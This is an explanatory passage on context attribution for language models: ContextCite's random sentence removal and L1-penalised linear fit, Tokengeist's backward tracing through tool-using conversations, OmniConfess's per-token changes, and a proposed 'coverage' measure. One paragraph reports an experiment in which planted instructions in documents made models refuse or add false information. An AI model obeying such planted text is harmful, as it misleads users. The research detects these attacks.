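Searching for the smallest sufficient subset takes many runs, because the number of runs grows with the square of the number of words. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way to estimate how a language model's answer depends on a text. Two of them later worked on AT2, which replaces most of the removals with learned attention coefficients. ContextCite usually treats each sentence of the text as one source:

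1. Remove a random set of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Record the probability *p* that the model gives to its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Repeat this, usually 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution score. In the simplest case, this is the average log-odds when the sentence is present minus the average when it is absent. The table applies this to two sentences about a lighthouse, first where either one is enough for the answer and then where the model needs both.

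| Sentences kept | Probability if either is enough | Probability if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score of each sentence | 2.9 | 2.9 |

A probability of 0.95 is 2.9 in log-odds, and 0.05 is −2.9. If either sentence is enough, the average log-odds are 2.9 with the first sentence and 0 without it. If both are needed, the average is 0 with it and −2.9 without it. The difference is 2.9 either way, so the scores are the same for a fact stated twice as for two facts that the answer needs together. When only one sentence is left, the fit predicts a probability of 0.81 instead of the true 0.95 in the first case, and 0.19 instead of 0.05 in the second.

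Real texts are often simpler than this. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, only two of the text's 98 sentences mattered much, and removing both had about the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even though the Wikipedia pages averaged 103 sentences. However, this method tests whether each sentence is necessary, so it misses facts that the text repeats.

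They also ran a test closer to sufficiency, in which Llama-3-8B answered again from only the highest-scoring sources. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the new answers were better on average than answers from the full text, even when as few as two top sentences were selected. But they kept the whole short document around each selected sentence, so the model saw more than two sentences.

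Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the linear fit by comparing its predictions with the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, the fit ranked these effects well in both question answering and summarization, and better than attention or gradients did. It did less well when each word counted as a separate source. The researchers suggest that a statement may depend on many individual words, or that words may depend on one another too strongly for a linear fit. A statement can therefore depend on only a few sentences but on many of the words in them.

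### What the sparsity penalty assumes

With 98 sentences and only 32 runs, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the results perfectly. ContextCite chooses among them by adding a penalty (the L1 penalty also used in the attention probes) and minimizing

(1/2*n*) Σᵣ (*y*ᵣ − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ᵣⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|

Here *n* is the number of runs, *y*ᵣ is the log-odds in run *r*, *b* is a constant, *w*ⱼ is the score of sentence *j*, and *v*ᵣⱼ is 1 if the sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't. The penalty pushes small scores to exactly zero, which works well if an answer depends on a few sentences. If the answer depends a little on many sentences, the scores will make it seem to depend on fewer than it does.

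Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01. With many runs and no further scaling of the inputs, this lowers positive scores by 0.04, or to zero if they are smaller than that. If each of the 98 sentences added 0.03 to the log-odds, removing them all would lower the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.5, but every sentence would get a score of zero.

Random removal causes a similar problem for answers that need many facts at once. In the two-sentence example each sentence scored 2.9, and the score halves with each further sentence the answer needs. With nine needed sentences, each scores about 0.02, which the penalty sets to zero. Only about one run in 512 would keep all nine, so 32 runs would probably never include all the evidence the model needs. Nine sentences that repeat the same fact would also get this score, because at least one copy would nearly always remain. Real models probably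 lose confidence more gradually, but the number of non-zero scores is still a poor measure of how much evidence an answer needs.

The scores differ widely between two of the paper's examples for Llama-3-8B. In the first, the model answered that Steven Wilson had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The four highest scores, between 1.5 and 1.8, went to sentences about Wilson and his album, so the evidence was spread almost evenly over several statements. In the second, the model correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, but the two highest scores were only 0.04 and 0.01. Those scores are concentrated, but so small that their concentration is almost meaningless. The model may have known the answer from training, or the article may have mentioned the party many times.

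Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause an answer from sources that support it. In a word-level example, a model correctly stated that nobody scored in the third quarter of a football game. The word with the highest score, 14.1, was in the sentence about the scoreless third quarter. The second highest, 7.1, was in a sentence about the scoreless first quarter, which has no bearing on the answer.

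They use this distinction to check answers by showing the model only the highest-scoring sources and asking whether the answer follows from them. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this predicted which answers were right considerably better than asking the same question with the full text. The check can use only a few sources without counting their small number for or against the answer.

### Wrong answers with a definite source

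A model can answer wrongly because it followed a single piece of text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to make models refuse a request or add false information. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and attack. A detector based on the broad-support hypothesis would rightly flag these answers, but one based on the narrow-support hypothesis would accept them.

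An error can also originate several steps back. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may depend only on the first, and ContextCite might then find no source for it in the document. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such chains in multi-turn conversations where a model calls tools. The method scores all earlier turns for their influence on a statement, selects up to three, and repeats the process for each selected turn that the model wrote. If a turn contains a tool's result, the method goes back to the request that produced it. It stops at text from the user or the system's instructions.

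In one conversation, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Scoring all the earlier turns only once puts most of the weight on the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tracing backwards shows that the claim depended on several older turns. It leads to an earlier decision that the customer was eligible, which was based on the customer's health reason and an insurance record that the assistant had looked up using an ID from the start of the conversation.

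Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. They labelled some statements as hallucinations, including cases where the model picked the wrong value from relevant evidence. A model would make this error if it quoted a booking's old price after the customer had changed the booking. They report that tracing made it considerably easier to find where a wrong value had entered the conversation. Such an error could depend on just as few tokens as a correct answer, because the model would be relying on the old price instead of the new one.

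They also separated statements with one original source from those with several. On statements with several sources, tracing reached an F1 of 52% for the links between turns, compared with 23% for scoring once. For statements that reached their source through intermediate turns, the figures were 70% and less than 35%. Statements with several sources were the hardest kind, perhaps partly because the method is set to keep only the links from each turn that score at least 85% as high as the strongest one, so it drops sources that are necessary but weaker.

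These figures measure agreement with chains of sources that language models labelled. No person wrote a chain from scratch, but three of the researchers reviewed the first set of labels for 100 statements. The labels describe where the information came from, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what influenced the model internally.

### A few words of the answer

Evidence can also matter for only a few words of the answer. Rong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniConfess*, studied models that take text, images, audio and video. They keep the model's answer fixed, remove one whole type of input, such as all the audio, and calculate how much the probability of each word piece in the answer changes:

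δᵢ = ln *p*(token *i* | all input) − ln *p*(token *i* | input without the audio)

The answer is kept fixed because the model might otherwise write a different sentence, which couldn't be compared with the original word by word. When the sizes of these changes were added up over all types of input, 20% of the tokens accounted for 82% of the total change on average.

These are output tokens, so the result doesn't support the claim that hallucinations depend on few input tokens. The experiment removes a whole recording or image at once, so it can't show whether a word depended on one second of audio or on all of it. Rong and colleagues also calculated the figure only for hallucinated answers, and correct answers could well be just as uneven. For example, in "The lamp was first lit on 3 May 1871", the date depends on the history, while "on" mostly follows from the words before it.

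Short answers may also have increased the figure. The formula rounds the number of tokens up, so when an answer is just "Yes", that one token is the top 20% and always accounts for all of the change. Half of the study's datasets call for judgments of this kind. The result is more useful as another reason to measure concentration only on the words that depend on the evidence, instead of averaging over the whole answer.

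### Evidence used and evidence required

Whether three sentences are few or many depends on the question. A date may need one sentence, while a comparison needs at least two facts. Instead of asking whether an answer rests on few tokens, one could ask whether it rests on fewer facts than it requires:

coverage = required facts that the answer depends on / required facts

Suppose a model subtracts 1871 from 1964, misses the two-year delay, and answers that the lighthouse keepers lived in the house for 93 years.

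| Answer | Facts required | Required facts used | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 May 1871" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "91 years" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "93 years" | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| "Scotland" | the birthplace, which is missing | 0 | 0 |

A plain count of tokens would rank "93 years" as more broadly supported than the correct date. Measuring coverage shows that its support is too narrow, because the model used only two of the three facts it needed. "Scotland" has zero coverage, however strongly the model depends on "MacDonald", because the surname isn't the required fact. But full coverage doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can use all three facts and still get the subtraction wrong.

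It is hard to know what an answer requires, because somebody has to work out which facts it needs and whether the source contains them, and that is most of the work of checking the answer. Coverage would also be low for a true answer that the model already knew, even if the source fully supports it. This may have happened with Robert Askin's party. A test would have to remove all copies of a repeated fact together.

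Coverage would be easiest to test with questions written for the purpose. Several questions about the same document could require one, two or four facts, and some versions of the document could omit some of those facts. Researchers could then compare supported answers with guesses on questions that require the same number of facts. If guesses depended on fewer sentences at every level, depending on few sentences would be a real warning sign. If they did so only when all the questions were pooled, the number of sentences would mostly reflect the type of question. HotpotQA and the conversations collected by Tang and colleagues already contain answers with several sources, but the experiments on them measure how well a method finds the sources, not whether guesses depend on fewer sources.
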